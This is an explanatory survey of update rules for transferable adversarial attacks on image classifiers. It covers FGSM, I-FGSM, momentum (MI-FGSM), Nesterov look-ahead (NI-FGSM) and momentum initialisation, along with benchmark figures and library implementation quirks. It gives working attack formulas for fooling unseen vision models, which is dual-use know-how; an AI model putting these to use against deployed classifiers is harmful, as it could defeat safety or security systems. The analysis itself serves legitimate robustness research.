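# Momentum, Nesterov look-ahead, variance tuning and flatness-seeking in transferable adversarial attacks

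## What a transfer attack optimizes and how success is measured

An image classifier takes a picture, assigns a probability to each class on a fixed list, and predicts the class with the highest probability. An adversarial image is a picture that someone has altered, usually so slightly that a person would hardly notice, to make the classifier predict the wrong class. The direct way to make one is to compute how the classifier's output responds to a small change in each pixel and then change the pixels accordingly, but this requires access to the classifier's internals. In a transfer attack, the attacker lacks that access, so they make the adversarial image on a different classifier and hope that the target classifier also gets it wrong.

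The attacker uses one classifier, the surrogate model, to craft an image meant to fool another, the victim model. Transferability is how often an image that fools the surrogate also fools the victim. It ranges from a few percent to almost 100%, depending on the two models and the data, according to *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018). In this setting, the attacker never sees the victim's gradients and cannot test images on it. That is stricter than the usual "black-box" attack, which *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) defines as one where the attacker can observe only the target's outputs.

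*Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) sorts more than a hundred transfer attacks into six families. Some distort the image before each gradient calculation, some replace the loss function, some modify the surrogate or combine several surrogates, and some train a separate network to generate perturbations. Gradient-based attacks mainly change the update rule, which turns the surrogate's gradients into changes to the pixels. This family includes momentum, look-ahead, variance tuning and the search for flat maxima, which all start from the same simple iterative attack.

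### The optimization problem

Write *x* for the clean image, *y* for its true class and *J*(*x*, *y*) for the surrogate's loss, a number that is large when the surrogate does badly. The usual choice is the cross-entropy loss, which for a single correct class is just −log *p*(*y* | *x*), the negative logarithm of the probability that the surrogate gives to the right answer. If that probability is near 1 the loss is near 0, and the loss grows without bound as the probability falls towards 0. Training a network lowers this loss by changing the network's weights. An attack holds the weights fixed and raises the loss by changing the image:

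$$\max_{x'} \; J(x', y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|x' - x\|_\infty \le \epsilon$$

The constraint uses the l-infinity norm, which is the largest change to any single value in the image. Every colour value of every pixel may therefore change by up to ε, the perturbation limit, in either direction, and all of them may change by that much at once. The permitted images fill a box around *x*, which the literature calls a ball. The limit is a rough proxy for whether a person would notice the change. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) kept most of its experiments to ε of 16 or less, on the usual scale of 0 to 255, because people perceive such changes as slight noise if they perceive them at all.

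A transfer attack maximizes the loss of a surrogate model, but its success depends on the prediction of a different model, the victim. Reaching a higher loss on the surrogate therefore does not guarantee that the attack will fool the victim more often.

An attack of this form is untargeted, since any wrong class will do. A targeted attack has to produce a particular class the attacker chose beforehand, so it lowers the loss for that class instead of raising the loss for the true one. Targeted attacks transfer much worse. In Google Brain's NIPS 2017 competition, the organizers ran teams' attack and defence programs against each other. Kurakin and colleagues report a score of 0.78 for the best untargeted attack and 0.40 for the best targeted one, where 1 means success on every image against every defence. Even the 0.40 is weak evidence of transfer, because the winning team had observed no transferability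 in its targeted images and so computed them directly on several commonly used models.

### One step and many steps

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, solved a simplified version of the problem exactly. Suppose the loss were a linear function of the image near *x*. Then a perturbation η would change it by the sum, over all pixel values, of η<sub>i</sub> times the gradient *g*<sub>i</sub>. Each term is independent of the others, and each is largest when η<sub>i</sub> has the same sign as *g*<sub>i</sub> and is as big as the limit permits. The best perturbation is therefore +ε wherever the gradient is positive and −ε wherever it is negative. This gives the fast gradient sign method, FGSM:

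$$x^{adv} = x + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(x, y)\big)$$

Under this constraint, the sign of the gradient solves the linear problem exactly, even though it discards the size of each component. The constraint limits each pixel separately, so changing a pixel with a tiny gradient still adds something to the loss without reducing how far other pixels can move. The total gain is ε times the sum of the absolute gradients. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so many negligible contributions can add up to a large change in the output. Goodfellow and colleagues took this as the reason adversarial images exist.

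For logistic regression the method really does find the worst perturbation in the box. A deep network is only roughly linear, and a jump of 16 units in every pixel can carry the image well past the region where the gradient at *x* was a good guide. The obvious repair is to take smaller steps and recompute the gradient after each. Kurakin and colleagues introduced this as the basic iterative method, and most later papers call it I-FGSM:

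$$x_0 = x, \qquad x_{t+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\big\{x_t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(x_t, y)\big)\big\}$$

Here α is the step size and *T* is the number of steps. Clipping keeps each value within ε of its original and within the valid range of 0 to 255 by moving any value outside these bounds to the nearest allowed value. For example, with ε = 16, a pixel that starts at 250 can fall to 234 but can rise only to 255. A common variant, called projected gradient descent, differs only in starting from a random point within these bounds.

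In the iterative version, taking the sign also keeps the attack making progress when the gradient becomes very small. A step proportional to the gradient would then hardly move the image, whereas a sign step has the same length whatever the gradient's size.

The original version set α to 1 and the number of steps to the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε, which is 20 steps for ε = 16. Those 20 steps could move a pixel by more than 16, so the attack had to clip the perturbation at ε. Later papers mostly set α = ε/*T*. Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017) mention in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* that this is an alternative to clipping at ε, since *T* steps of that size add up to exactly ε and no pixel can exceed the limit. Pixel values must still be kept between 0 and 255.

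With α = ε/*T*, a pixel reaches the full limit only if its gradient keeps the same sign at every step. Over ten steps of 1.6, a pixel whose gradient is positive seven times and negative three times ends 6.4 units from where it started, whereas FGSM moves practically every pixel by the full 16. So two attacks with the same nominal limit can produce perturbations of quite different overall size. An experiment that raises *T* under this convention also shrinks α.

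### The puzzle

I-FGSM is a much better optimizer than FGSM. Using a ResNet-50 network as the surrogate, Wang and colleagues found that I-FGSM fooled the surrogate on 99.6% of images, against 49.2% for FGSM. But when they gave the same images to the victim, a VGG-16 network, I-FGSM fooled it only 36.5% of the time, against 54.6% for FGSM, despite using nine more gradients.

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) had already concluded in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* that single-step attacks were the best choice against an unknown model. They suggested, without testing it, that iterative attacks overfit the surrogate's particular parameters. Dong and colleagues tried four surrogates, each against three other normally trained networks. The single-step attack transferred better in ten of the twelve pairings, but I-FGSM led by three to five points in the other two, both with Inception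 v3 as the victim. The single-step attack also transferred better in all twelve pairings with adversarially trained victims (networks that had seen adversarial images during training), although neither attack did well against those.

I-FGSM is strong on the surrogate but usually, though not always, transfers poorly to the victim. Since 2017, research on update rules has looked for one that keeps this strength without transferring poorly.

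### The customary test

The standard images come from the NIPS 2017 competition. Kurakin and colleagues collected images that had not appeared in any public dataset, so that nobody could have tuned a method to them. They chose images that fit the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, the standard dataset for image classification, labelled them with a pretrained classifier and checked the labels by hand. Participants received a development set of 1,000 images, which papers usually call the "ImageNet-compatible" dataset. The competition drew the perturbation limit at random from 4, 8, 12 and 16 (out of 255). Later work mostly uses 16, the limit at which attacks look strongest.

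Wang and colleagues use the now-standard settings: 1,000 images, ε = 16/255, *T* = 10 and α = 1.6/255, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. Targeted attacks run for 300 steps. The benchmark shrinks the images from 299 by 299 pixels to 224 by 224. ResNet-50 is the surrogate unless a test requires something else. The victims are three other convolutional networks, four vision transformers (newer networks that process an image as a sequence of patches) and five defences.

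The attack success rate is the share of the *N* adversarial images that the victim *v* misclassifies:

$$\mathrm{ASR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[v(x_i^{adv}) \ne y_i\big]$$

A targeted attack succeeds when the victim predicts the chosen class. With 1,000 images and a success rate near 50%, sampling error alone is about three percentage points either way. Attacks tested on the same images share part of that error, so comparisons between them are somewhat more precise, but a one-point lead on one victim is still very weak evidence that one attack is better.

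The formula also includes images that the victim misclassified before the attack. If the victim gets 5% of the clean images wrong, an attack that does nothing scores about 5%. *SCOOTER* (2025), a framework in which people judge adversarial images, rejected the competition images partly because attackers would get some successes "for free", and partly because some of the pictures have watermarks or look edited. Errors on clean images may explain why one adversarially trained victim in the Wang benchmark shows a success rate of about 40% under both FGSM and I-FGSM. Dong and colleagues avoided the problem by choosing 1,000 ImageNet images that all of their models classified correctly.

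Kurakin and colleagues used a third measure, the transfer rate, in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*. It is the fraction of images that also fool the victim, counting only those that the surrogate classified correctly when clean and wrongly after the attack. They also reported the plain error rate in an appendix. The choice of measure matters a good deal for the puzzle.

| Source | Surrogate → victim | Images counted | FGSM | I-FGSM |
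|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | ResNet-50 → VGG-16 | all | 54.6% | 36.5% |
| Dong and colleagues | Inception v3 → Inception v4 | those all models classify correctly when clean | 28.2% | 22.8% |
| Kurakin and colleagues | Inception v3 → a second Inception v3 | those that newly fooled the surrogate | 56% | 46% |
| Kurakin and colleagues | the same pair | all | 52% | 51% |

The last two rows use the same models and attacks, but the single step's advantage shrinks from ten points to one. FGSM fools the surrogate less often, so its transfer rate is calculated over fewer images, and presumably more of those are easy to misclassify. The plain error rates are also flawed, because an ordinary Inception v3 got about 22% of clean images wrong in that study, so the attack probably didn't cause a large part of either the 52% or the 51%. The Dong figures have neither flaw and still show the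 puzzle, but its size depends heavily on the pair of models and on what is counted. Success rates from papers with different counting rules are not comparable.

### Counting gradients

Nearly all the computation in these attacks goes into gradient evaluations. A gradient evaluation runs one image forward through the surrogate to get the loss, then backward to get the gradient for every pixel. FGSM needs one gradient evaluation per image, while I-FGSM needs *T*, which is ten in the standard test.

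For these two attacks, the number of steps and the number of gradient evaluations are practically the same, which is perhaps why papers so often report only *T*. The two numbers differ when an attack computes gradients at more than one point per step. Several update rules in the Wang benchmark do this, averaging the gradients at a number of sampled points before each step. An attack that uses the current image and 20 neighbours at each of ten steps makes 210 gradient evaluations, but its *T* is still 10. Combining surrogates has the same effect. The winning untargeted entry in the 2017 competition ran ten steps on eight networks at once, or 80 passes per image. Its median time for a batch of 100 images was 423 seconds, compared with 17 for the organizers' FGSM baseline and a permitted maximum of 500.

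An attacker with a few images and a decent graphics card may not care about the gradient count, since the computation runs on their own machine and the victim never sees it. Sampling also takes less wall-clock time than the count suggests, because the gradients within one step can be computed in parallel, while successive steps must run in order. But the count matters for deciding what caused an improvement. If a new rule beats I-FGSM while using 21 times as many gradients, the improvement might come from the rule or from the extra computation, and we can't tell which from the comparison.

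A matched budget removes that ambiguity by giving every attack the same ε and the same number of gradient evaluations. *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2018) fixed the number of gradient calculations at 100 per image for all its multi-step attacks on single ImageNet models to make the comparison fair. This did not become standard practice. The common settings of Wang and colleagues fix ε, α and *T* but let the number of samples per step vary by attack, so in their main comparison of update rules I-FGSM uses ten gradient evaluations while some other attacks use many times that.

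## Momentum in the iterative sign attack

I-FGSM computes ten gradients and uses each one for a single step. Dong and colleagues proposed stepping in the direction of a running sum of the gradients instead, and called this the momentum iterative fast gradient sign method (MI-FGSM). It needs memory for one extra array the size of the image but no extra gradient evaluations, so any comparison with I-FGSM at the same ε and *T* is at a matched budget.

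Polyak proposed momentum in 1964 to speed up iterative optimization methods. It can carry a search through narrow valleys and past small humps. Dong and colleagues hoped it would also carry an attack past poor local maxima, by which they meant points where the surrogate's loss is high for reasons specific to the surrogate.

### The algorithm

The attack starts at the clean image, *x*<sub>0</sub> = *x*, with an empty sum, *g*<sub>0</sub> = 0. It then repeats two updates *T* times:

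$$g_{t+1} = \mu \cdot g_t + \frac{\nabla_x J(x_t, y)}{\|\nabla_x J(x_t, y)\|_1}$$

$$x_{t+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\big\{x_t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(g_{t+1})\big\}$$

To update the running sum, the attack computes the gradient at the current image and divides it by its l1 norm, the sum of the absolute values of its entries. It then multiplies the old running sum by the decay factor μ and adds the normalised gradient. To update the image, it moves each pixel value by α in the direction given by the sign of the new running sum, then clips the result to the permitted box. When μ = 0, the old running sum has no effect and MI-FGSM becomes I-FGSM.

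The original algorithm sets α = ε/*T*, so it needs no clip to ε. The 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues includes the clip in its formula, which matters when α is larger. Clipping changes the image but not the momentum, so a pixel at its limit stays there until enough opposing gradients have cancelled its accumulated sum. In I-FGSM, a single opposing gradient would bring it back.

The decay factor sets how much old gradients count. Writing *ĝ*<sub>i</sub> for the normalised gradient at image *x*<sub>i</sub>, the sum works out as

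$$g_{t+1} = \hat g_t + \mu\,\hat g_{t-1} + \mu^2\,\hat g_{t-2} + \dots + \mu^t\,\hat g_0$$

With μ = 0.5, the first gradient has a weight of 1/512 by the tenth step. With μ = 1, every power of μ is 1, so all past gradients count equally. Dong and colleagues used μ = 1 after finding that the attack's success rate on the victim models peaked near that value, and most later papers do the same.

Earlier gradients influence the finished image more than later ones, even though the sum weights them equally. The first gradient is included in the sum at all ten steps, while the last is included only at the tenth. The newest gradient also makes up a shrinking share of the sum, from all of it at step one to one of ten equally weighted terms at step ten, so the update direction in MI-FGSM becomes harder to change as the attack proceeds.

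### A two-pixel example

Suppose an image has just two pixel values, A and B, and the attack takes three steps. The normalised gradients are (0.6, 0.4), (0.7, −0.3) and (0.8, 0.2), and μ is 1.

| Step | Normalised gradient (A, B) | I-FGSM moves | Momentum sum (A, B) | MI-FGSM moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.6, 0.4) | A up, B up | (0.6, 0.4) | A up, B up |
| 2 | (0.7, −0.3) | A up, B down | (1.3, 0.1) | A up, B up |
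| 3 | (0.8, 0.2) | A up, B up | (2.1, 0.3) | A up, B up |

I-FGSM reverses B at step two and then reverses it back. MI-FGSM never reverses it, because the 0.4 from step one outweighs the −0.3. If ε is 15 and each step is 5, I-FGSM ends with A changed by 15 and B by only 5, while MI-FGSM changes both by 15. (The example gives both attacks the same three gradients. In a real attack the images differ after step two, so the gradients at step three would too.)

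With these gradients, B keeps its direction at step two only if μ is above 0.75. If μ = 0.5, for example, the sum for B is 0.5 × 0.4 − 0.3 = −0.1, so MI-FGSM reverses B just as I-FGSM does.

Momentum biases the update toward the earlier direction, whether or not that direction was good. If the gradients for B had been 0.4, −0.3 and −0.3, the sums would be 0.4, 0.1 and −0.2, so MI-FGSM would reverse B's direction one step later than I-FGSM. This delay helps when the reversals are mostly noise and hurts when they reflect a real change in the loss.

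### Normalising the gradient

Dong and colleagues normalise the gradient because they noticed that its size varies between iterations. The cross-entropy loss makes this almost inevitable. Its derivative with respect to the true class's logit (the raw score that the network converts into a probability) is *p* − 1, where *p* is the surrogate's probability for the true class. This derivative goes from −0.01 when *p* is 99% to −0.99 when the attack has pushed *p* down to 1%. The gradient at the pixels also depends on the rest of the network, but it too tends to grow as *p* falls.

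Without normalisation, a gradient from late in the attack could be around a hundred times larger than the first one, so the early gradients would hardly affect the sum, even with μ = 1. Dividing each gradient by its own norm gives them comparable weight, and according to Dong and colleagues, any norm would work. I-FGSM doesn't need this step because it takes the sign of each gradient separately, and dividing by a positive number doesn't change the sign.

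Released code does not always follow the formula. thu-ml's *Source code for ares.attack.mim*, from the ARES attack library, does divide the gradient by its l1 norm, adding a tiny constant to the norm to avoid division by zero. Torchattacks, a PyTorch attack library, divides by the mean of the absolute values instead. So does a GitHub script for DI-2-FGSM, a later attack that randomly resizes and pads the image before computing the gradient.

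MI-FGSM produces the same adversarial example whether it divides each gradient by the sum or the mean of its absolute values. The mean is the sum divided by the number of pixel values, which is 150,528 for a 224 by 224 RGB image, so using the mean makes the normalised gradient and the momentum 150,528 times larger at every step. This doesn't change the sign of the momentum, and MI-FGSM uses only the sign to update the image.

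Whether the gradient is divided by the mean or the sum of its absolute values matters a great deal for any attack that uses the momentum's size. NI-FGSM, the look-ahead version of MI-FGSM, evaluates the gradient at *x*<sub>t</sub> + α·μ·*g*<sub>t</sub> rather than at *x*<sub>t</sub>. With α = 1.6 and μ = 1, dividing by the mean puts that point an average of 1.6 units per pixel value away after the first step. Dividing by the sum puts it about 0.00001 units away, at practically the same image. Torchattacks also uses the mean in its NI-FGSM code, so its look-ahead does move. Implementing the published formula literally, with the sum, would produce an attack almost identical to MI-FGSM.

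### The original experiments

Dong and colleagues compared MI-FGSM with FGSM and I-FGSM on the same surrogates (Inception v3, Inception v4, Inception-ResNet v2 and ResNet-152) and the same victims, with ε = 16, ten steps and μ = 1. With Inception v3 as the surrogate and Inception v4 as the victim, I-FGSM succeeded 22.8% of the time and MI-FGSM 48.8%. With Inception-ResNet v2 as the surrogate and Inception v3 as the victim, the rates were 37.8% and 69.8%. MI-FGSM did better in all 24 pairings of surrogate and victim.

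The averages below, calculated from the published figures, set these results beside those of the 2026 benchmark, where ResNet-50 is the surrogate.

| Source | Tested on | FGSM | I-FGSM | MI-FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dong and colleagues | the surrogate itself | 65.4% | 99.5% | 99.5% |
| Dong and colleagues | other normally trained networks | 28.6% | 24.2% | 52.4% |
| Dong and colleagues | adversarially trained networks | 10.6% | 7.0% | 17.0% |
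| Wang and colleagues | three convolutional networks | 45.2% | 29.3% | 49.6% |
| Wang and colleagues | four vision transformers | 16.0% | 12.3% | 22.8% |
| Wang and colleagues | five defences | 28.9% | 24.6% | 31.5% |

The gain over I-FGSM has held up well. It appears on every victim in the newer benchmark, including transformers, which were not yet used as image classifiers when Dong and colleagues wrote, although it is only about a point on two of the five defences. MI-FGSM's lead over the single-step attack, FGSM, has shrunk from 24 points on normally trained networks in 2017 to about four on the newer benchmark's convolutional networks. FGSM does slightly better than MI-FGSM against DiffPure, a defence that tries to clean the image before classifying it (15.8% against 13.3%). The two studies used different surrogates, victims and images, so it's hard to say which of these caused the drop.

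Dong and colleagues also varied the number of steps from one to ten, with Inception v3 as the surrogate. With one step, the momentum sum is the first gradient, so FGSM, I-FGSM and MI-FGSM are the same attack and succeed against Inception v4 28.2% of the time. As the number of steps increases, I-FGSM's success rate on the victims gradually declines while MI-FGSM's stays high, and by ten steps the gap is 26 points. This is the best evidence in the paper that extra steps need not harm transfer.

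Another test varied ε from 1 to 40 with a fixed step size of 1, so a larger limit also meant more steps. Success against ResNet-152 rose roughly linearly for all three attacks, and fastest for MI-FGSM. An attacker using MI-FGSM can therefore reach a given success rate with a less visible perturbation.

#### Steadier directions

To explain the improvement, Dong and colleagues measured the cosine similarity of successive perturbations, averaged over 1,000 images, and found that it was higher for MI-FGSM than for I-FGSM. Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. They concluded that momentum steadies the direction of the attack, which helps it escape small regions where only the surrogate makes a mistake.

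The measurement shows that the path is steadier, but this is expected because successive momentum sums share all but one of their terms. Even if the individual gradients were equally long and all at right angles to each other, the sums after one and two steps would have a cosine similarity of 0.71, and those after nine and ten steps 0.95. Taking signs lowers these figures to about 0.50 and 0.80 if the entries are roughly normally distributed.

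Real gradients are quite close to this case. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Boosting the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks with Global Momentum Initialization*, found that the similarity between gradients from different steps was nearly zero before accumulation and rose quickly after it. Much of the steadiness must therefore come from the addition itself. Steadiness could still be what makes the images transfer, but the cosine measurement can't establish that, since it would be much the same if steadiness had no effect on transfer.

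#### Larger perturbations

Dong and colleagues' second explanation was that steadier directions produce larger perturbations. In the two-pixel example, MI-FGSM moved B three times as far as I-FGSM did under the same limit. MI-FGSM may transfer better simply because it uses more of the allowed change.

This may account for some of the gain over I-FGSM, but not for the gain over FGSM, which already moves almost every pixel by the full ε. MI-FGSM can't produce a larger perturbation than that, yet it succeeded 52.4% of the time, compared with 28.6% for FGSM, so the direction of the perturbation must matter as well as its size.

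The appendix repeats the experiment with a limit on the l2 norm, the straight-line length of the perturbation. Instead of taking signs, each step follows the gradient, or the momentum sum, rescaled to a fixed length. The average success rates on other normally trained networks were 42.5% for the single-step attack, 42.3% for the iterative one and 68.5% with momentum, so momentum helps without the sign operation too. Perturbation size may still be a factor, because ten short steps cover the full permitted length only if they all point the same way. But the single-step attack always covers the full length, and its success rate was still 26 points lower than with momentum.

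#### Several surrogates and the 2017 competition

Momentum further improves attacks on several surrogates at once. Dong and colleagues averaged the logits of three networks, attacked the combination and tested the images on a fourth. With Inception v4 as the victim, the success rate was 61.0% without momentum and 81.2% with it. MI-FGSM on Inception-ResNet v2 alone reached 62.1% on the same victim, so one surrogate with momentum matched three without it, using a third of the gradient evaluations. However, an attacker wouldn't know in advance which surrogate to pick, and the other two reached only about 49%.

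MI-FGSM with six surrogates and 20 steps succeeded against adversarially trained victims 23% to 40% of the time, roughly twice as often as I-FGSM. In targeted attacks, even with six surrogates and ε raised to 48, three times the usual limit, MI-FGSM produced the chosen class only 11% to 18% of the time on normally trained victims and less than 1% of the time on adversarially trained ones.

The team entered MI-FGSM in the NIPS 2017 competition and won both the untargeted and targeted attack tracks, using μ = 1 in each. The wins made the method famous, but they are weak evidence of how much momentum contributed, because the untargeted entry also used eight surrogates and the targeted entry attacked common models directly.

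### Starting with momentum already built up

MI-FGSM's running sum of gradients starts empty, so its first step uses only one gradient, as in I-FGSM, and its second uses only two. These two steps make up a fifth of the ten-step attack. Wang, Chen and colleagues call this problem "gradient elimination" and propose filling the sum before the attack begins.

They support the idea with a short derivation. If the loss is nearly linear over a small step, moving in the sign direction of the gradient at one point raises the loss at another point more when the gradients at the two points agree. They infer that an attack should keep its gradients consistent from the start. But the derivation only explains why consistent gradients raise the surrogate's loss, which I-FGSM already raises very well. It does not explain why they should help against a victim model.

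Global momentum initialisation first runs MI-FGSM for five preliminary steps, each ten times the normal size. With the usual α of 1.6, each of these steps is 16 units, the whole perturbation limit, so the preliminary run samples gradients far from the clean image. The attack then discards the altered image but keeps the momentum, returns to the clean image and takes its ten normal steps. The preliminary run supplies five of the six gradients in the momentum sum at the first normal step, and five of 15 at the tenth.

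This raised MI-FGSM's success on normally trained victims by 9 to 15 points with each of four surrogates. On adversarially trained victims, the change ranged from a loss of 0.8 points to a gain of 1.9, which is hardly distinguishable from no effect with 1,000 images. When the attack was combined with three image transformations, the gain against the three adversarially trained victims was 7 to 11 points with Inception v3 as the surrogate.

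Zhang, Yao and Wang (2024), in *Bag of Tricks to Boost Adversarial Transferability*, argued that a single preliminary run can still pick up the peculiarities of whichever local maximum it happens to approach. Their random global initialisation starts several runs from random points within ε of the clean image, averages the momentum from all of them and begins the real attack with that average. They tested both kinds of initialisation on 10,000 ImageNet images and averaged success over their test models:

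| Surrogate | Attack | Empty start | Global initialisation | Random global initialisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | MI-FGSM | 55.6% | 60.7% | 64.4% |
| VGG-16 | NI-FGSM | 57.4% | 56.9% | 64.8% |
| ResNet-18 | MI-FGSM | 62.1% | 67.6% | 70.5% |
| ResNet-18 | NI-FGSM | 63.7% | 63.6% | 70.6% |
| DenseNet-121 | MI-FGSM | 79.7% | 84.9% | 88.8% |
| DenseNet-121 | NI-FGSM | 82.3% | 84.8% | 89.8% |
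| ViT | MI-FGSM | 66.2% | 72.2% | 75.3% |
| ViT | NI-FGSM | 66.9% | 70.2% | 74.4% |

For MI-FGSM, global initialisation consistently added five or six points, and random starts added another three or four. For NI-FGSM, global initialisation did not help on VGG-16 or ResNet-18, though it did on DenseNet-121 and the vision transformer ViT. Wang, Chen and colleagues had found gains for NI-FGSM with all four of their surrogates. Whether a single preliminary run helps NI-FGSM seems to depend on the surrogate, while random starts helped in every case tested.

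These gains require more computation. Global initialisation raises the number of gradient evaluations from ten to 15, or to 14 if the code reuses the gradient at the clean image, where both the preliminary run and the real attack begin. Random global initialisation needs ten evaluations plus one for each step from each start. Zhang and colleagues used five starts but did not specify the number of steps. They put the overhead at around 50%, which fits one step per start and a total of 15 evaluations. However, they also describe the single-start version as equivalent to global initialisation, which takes five preliminary steps. Five steps from each of five starts would bring the total to 35, and the 50% could then refer to running time, since separate starts can run in parallel.

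The extra computation alone is unlikely to explain the gain from global initialisation. Zhang and colleagues also tried MI-FGSM with one to 20 steps, and its best result on VGG-16 after tuning was 56.7%. That is four points below the 60.7% from global initialisation at 15 gradients, so the five additional gradients seem more useful before the attack than as ordinary steps at the end. The same comparison favours random starts if they use 15 gradients, but is inconclusive if they use 35.

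It is also unclear how much of the benefit of random starts depends on momentum. The success rate kept rising as Zhang and colleagues increased the number of starts, and ten starts beat one by almost ten points on average across the attacks they tested. Extra starts add gradients from more places around the clean image without lengthening the preliminary runs, and averaging such gradients might help even in an attack without momentum.

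## Nesterov look-ahead and its extensions

MI-FGSM takes its gradient at the current image, although the accumulated sum of past gradients already largely determines the direction of the next step. *Nesterov Accelerated Gradient and Scale Invariance for Adversarial Attacks* (Lin, Song and colleagues, 2019) adapted a method that Yurii Nesterov published in 1983 to transfer attacks. Its attack takes the gradient a little further along, near the point to which momentum is about to carry the image. Later attacks look ahead in a different direction or average the gradients at several points.

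### Nesterov's method in ordinary optimization

Suppose we want to minimize a function *f*(θ). Ordinary momentum keeps a velocity *v*. At each step it shrinks the velocity by a factor μ, adds a push downhill of size η times the gradient, and moves by the result:

$$v_{t+1} = \mu v_t - \eta \nabla f(\theta_t), \qquad \theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + v_{t+1}$$

The term μ*v*<sub>t</sub> will be part of the move whatever the new gradient turns out to be. Nesterov's method therefore computes the gradient at the point to which that term leads:

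$$v_{t+1} = \mu v_t - \eta \nabla f(\theta_t + \mu v_t), \qquad \theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + v_{t+1}$$

The function *f*(θ) = θ²/2 has its minimum at 0 and its gradient equal to θ. If θ is 1, the velocity is −2, μ is 0.9 and η is 0.5, the old velocity scaled by μ would alone carry θ to −0.8, past the minimum. Ordinary momentum then adds a step based on the gradient at 1, which moves θ further left to −1.3. Nesterov's method uses the gradient at −0.8 instead, which moves θ back toward the minimum, to −0.4.

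For smooth convex functions, Nesterov proved that his method's error shrinks in proportion to 1/*k*² after *k* steps, whereas the guarantee for plain gradient descent is 1/*k*. The proof doesn't carry over to these attacks, because a network's loss doesn't satisfy the convexity assumption and the attacks step along the sign of the gradient instead of the gradient itself. Even if it did, it would only describe how quickly the surrogate's loss rises.

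### NI-FGSM

NI-FGSM changes one thing in MI-FGSM, the point at which it computes the gradient:

$$\tilde x_t = x_t + \alpha \cdot \mu \cdot g_t$$

Both updates are otherwise the same as in MI-FGSM. The attack uses the look-ahead point only to compute the gradient, and still steps from *x*<sub>t</sub>. Each step requires one gradient evaluation, so NI-FGSM and MI-FGSM have a matched budget when they share ε and *T*. Their first steps are identical because *g*<sub>0</sub> is zero, which makes the look-ahead point equal to *x*<sub>0</sub>.

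NI-FGSM does not quite follow Nesterov's method, in which the look-ahead covers exactly the part of the move that is already fixed. NI-FGSM moves every pixel value by α, but its look-ahead shifts each value by αμ times its entry in *g*<sub>t</sub>. The two distances are similar only if the entries of *g*<sub>t</sub> are around 1 in size, and with the published formula they are far from that size.

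### The size of the look-ahead

The Nesterov look-ahead moves the image far less than the attack's actual step does. Attacks of this period mostly used images of 299 by 299 pixels, which have 268,203 colour values. Each normalised gradient has an l1 norm of 1, and with μ = 1, the last look-ahead in a ten-step attack uses the sum of nine of them. The l1 norm of that sum is at most 9, reached only if the gradients never disagree in sign, so its entries have an average absolute size of at most 9/268,203, or about 0.00003. Multiplying by a step size of 1.6 gives an average shift of about 0.00005 on the scale of 0 to 255, some 30,000 times smaller than the actual step.

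Even a gradient entry 100 times the average would shift its pixel value by only 0.005. The first look-ahead is smaller still. If the code stores pixel values between 0 and 1 in the usual 32-bit format, the average shift is about 2 × 10<sup>−8</sup>. Representable numbers between 0.5 and 1 are 6 × 10<sup>−8</sup> apart, so rounding would erase the look-ahead for a typical pixel in that range.

With division by the mean, the first look-ahead is a full step on average, and later ones grow with the sum of the accumulated gradients. Nine mutually orthogonal gradients would give a look-ahead of about three steps, while nine identical ones would give nine steps, or 14.4 units, which is nearly the whole perturbation limit.

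Torchattacks, which divides the gradient by its mean absolute value, doesn't clip the look-ahead point, so the point can fall outside the permitted ε-box or even outside the valid pixel range. By default, it runs ten steps with ε = 8/255 and α = 2/255, so the first look-ahead already shifts pixels by a quarter of ε on average.

The published results almost certainly come from the longer look-ahead. Torchattacks describes its code for the combined attack from the same paper as modified from the original authors' repository, and that code also divides by the mean. The size of the gains also suggests the longer look-ahead, because a shift of 0.00005 could flip the signs of a few entries already close to zero but could hardly produce a consistent gain of several percentage points.

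### What the look-ahead adds

Lin and colleagues compared NI-FGSM directly with MI-FGSM only in graphs, where NI-FGSM performs better at the same number of iterations. Their stated settings are also slightly inconsistent, because 16 iterations with a step size of 1.6 could move a pixel by 25.6, which means α is not ε/*T*.

The same paper introduced the scale-invariance method, which relies on the observation that a network's loss changes little when all pixel values are divided by the same number. At each step, the method averages the gradients of five copies of the image, with pixel values divided by 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16. It can be added to MI-FGSM or NI-FGSM, and requires five gradient evaluations per step instead of one. Results for the combined attack, SI-NI-FGSM, are therefore weak evidence of the look-ahead's own effect.

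Wang, Lin and colleagues (2021) report separate results for Nesterov look-ahead and scaled copies in *Boosting Adversarial Transferability through Enhanced Momentum*. With Inception v3 as the surrogate, MI-FGSM fooled three other normally trained networks 40.9% of the time on average, compared with 47.8% for NI-FGSM and 66.9% for MI-FGSM with scaled copies. On three adversarially trained networks, the averages were 11.2%, 10.8% and 26.8%, respectively. The scaled copies probably account for most of the combined attack's strength, but they require five times as much computation.

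The table also includes other surrogates from that study and the results with ResNet-50 from the 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues. All averages exclude the surrogate itself.

| Surrogate | Victims | MI-FGSM | NI-FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | three normally trained networks | 40.9% | 47.8% |
| Inception v3 | three adversarially trained networks | 11.2% | 10.8% |
| Inception v4 | three normally trained networks | 47.6% | 53.7% |
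| Inception v4 | three adversarially trained networks | 13.0% | 12.8% |
| four networks together | three adversarially trained networks | 33.0% | 33.0% |
| ResNet-50 | three convolutional networks | 49.6% | 54.9% |
| ResNet-50 | four vision transformers | 22.8% | 24.7% |
| ResNet-50 | five defences | 31.5% | 31.4% |

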